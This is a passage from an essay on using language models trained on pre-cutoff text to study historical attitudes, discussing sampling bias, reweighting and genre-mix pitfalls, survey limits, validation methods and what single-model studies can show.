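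Economic historians have a further reason to use models trained only on text from before a cutoff date. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out that a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't forget the war that followed. They belong to the team behind Ranke-4B, and they hope such models will extend measures of attitudes back to times before surveys existed.

Historical models would also allow experiments that can't be run on the past itself. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* suggests fine-tuning models with and without the "New Woman" novels, which may have changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century. A difference between the models would show that the novels' content can change a model's answers about marriage. It wouldn't show that the novels changed their readers' opinions, because readers could dislike a novel or never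 finish it.

### Objections to the analogy

The correlation of 0.9 is for living populations, and a modern model may have learned about similar experiments from its training text. Other tests were less encouraging. *The AI interviewer* cites Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is an average difference between two conditions, and an interaction is a difference that depends on something else, such as the kind of person. A psychological effect that was different in 1800 would be an interaction, because its size would depend on the period.

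A model's answers can also vary too little. *Using large language models to facilitate academic work in the psychological sciences* describes a study by Park and colleagues in which a model gave nearly the same answer every time to some questions about politics and moral philosophy. Underwood and colleagues note that people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people do now. Uniform answers would be especially misleading about the past, because no survey could reveal the missing variation.

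Yakura and colleagues also cite Poibeau's doubt that a model of texts is a model of the minds behind them. People don't always write what they think. For example, a newspaper editor may print what advertisers will tolerate, and a son may write dutiful letters to a father he resents. Yakura and colleagues accept this limit and say that talking to a historical model doesn't establish what people of its time believed.

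*Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes language models as historical texts themselves. Using them that way avoids much of the problem. A historian could treat talkie's answer about divorce as a rough summary of its sources and check it against particular books. The resulting claim would be a more modest one about what people printed before 1931.

### Who wrote, and what survived

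Varnum concedes that surviving text overrepresents the educated elite. He suggests adjusting the models, or reweighting their answers, based on what psychologists know about the effects of social class today. This assumes that class affected people the same way in the past, which a historical model might be built to test.

Reweighting can even increase the error. In another invented example, professional families make up 10% of a town but wrote 80% of its surviving text. A model approves of strict schooling 40% of the time when it answers as a professional and 70% when it answers as a labourer. Weighting by text gives 46% approval, and weighting by population gives 67%. If the model is right about professionals but only 55% of labourers actually approved, the true figure for the town is 53.5%, and reweighting increases the error from 7.5 points to 13.5. This could happen if the model had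 learned about labourers mainly from professionals who wrote about them.

Göttlich and colleagues cite Ahmad's warning that the result also depends on which archives survive, which documents libraries digitise and which languages dominate. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) warns that online text overrepresents recent periods, whose views can crowd out older ones. A historical corpus can have the same problem, as with TypewriterLM, whose text is mostly from the nineteenth century.

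A deliberate search can add perspectives that a collection lacks. For *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues sought out books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. Such a search makes a collection more varied, but it doesn't show how many people held each view.

A change in a corpus's mix of genres can look like a change in values. Suppose 80% of relevant passages in sermons and 40% in novels support obedience, in both 1800 and 1900. If the corpus for 1800 is 60% sermons and 40% novels, and the corpus for 1900 is 20% sermons and 80% novels, overall support falls from 64% to 48%. Models trained on the two corpora could show this 16-point decline even though support within each genre had not changed.

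Researchers can use the same mix of texts for both years, but this might remove a real change, since people may have bought fewer sermons because they cared less about obedience. Science News' *AI can measure our cultural history. But is it accurate?* describes a related finding by Baumard and colleagues, which supports the idea that economic growth led to more love stories. Baumard attributes this to affluence letting people think beyond survival. A growing market for novels could produce a similar trend, so counting stories alone does not show that people valued love more.

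### What survey averages leave out

For a living culture, the survey is the evidence about people. A model that matches it adds nothing to that evidence, although the match may justify a cautious guess about questions that weren't on it. Survey answers can also differ from what people think or do. Some people say what they want the interviewer to hear, and a father who says children should learn independence may still punish his own for arguing. Nor does an average show how much people care. Half of a population may call divorce justifiable without having thought much about it, while the other half votes based on the issue.

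The choice of questions also matters. Underwood and colleagues discuss a review of more than 90 datasets about culture, which concentrate on subjects such as values, food, kinship terms and etiquette. They argue that such work often looks at culture from the outside and reduces it to what distinguishes one group from another. An international survey needs questions that make sense everywhere, so it can miss an obligation that is important in one country and has no name in the others. A model could match every Egyptian average in the World Values Survey and still give a wrong account of what an Egyptian family expects of an eldest son.

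### Checking a model against other evidence

The best test of a claim about past people would use records that were not in the model's training text. Varnum suggests comparing models with historical sources that cover more of the population. Göttlich and colleagues describe work by Cummins and Noble, who use wills from 1300 to 1850 to measure how sincere religious language was. Wills came mostly from people with property, but many of them never published anything. Researchers could keep the wills out of the training text and record the model's predictions about religious belief in each period before looking at the measurements.

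Expert opinion is a weaker check. When three experts judged whether answers were plausible for 1914, they agreed 79.4% of the time after some practice. But they called about two thirds of the answers plausible, so they would have agreed about 54% of the time by chance. Agreement between two historical models is also weak evidence if both were trained on books from the same library. It would be more convincing if one had been trained on newspapers and the other on private letters.

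### What one model is enough for

One model is enough to prove that an effect is possible. After training on bird names, one model answered as if it were the nineteenth century, which shows that narrow data can have broad effects. Developers can start testing for such effects before they know how often they happen.

A study of one model can also refute a general rule. Training Bielik on American survey answers made its answers for Chinese groups worse, so such training doesn't always affect only the target group. A second model without this problem wouldn't change that. The result must be reliable for the one model, which requires comparing the trained model with the original on enough questions to rule out chance.

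Studying a single model also makes it easier to look for a mechanism, because researchers can change one part at a time and keep the rest the same. They can remove a vector, replace one set of training examples, or test a copy saved halfway through training. Their findings may not apply to other models. For example, later training changed the internal separation of moral concepts differently in Llama and Qwen models. Still, the next study can test the specific mechanism they found on other base models.

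Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a single success shows that a method can work. When survey training failed on Qwen3-4B, the cause could have been the method, the model or the training settings, so the same method might have worked on another model.
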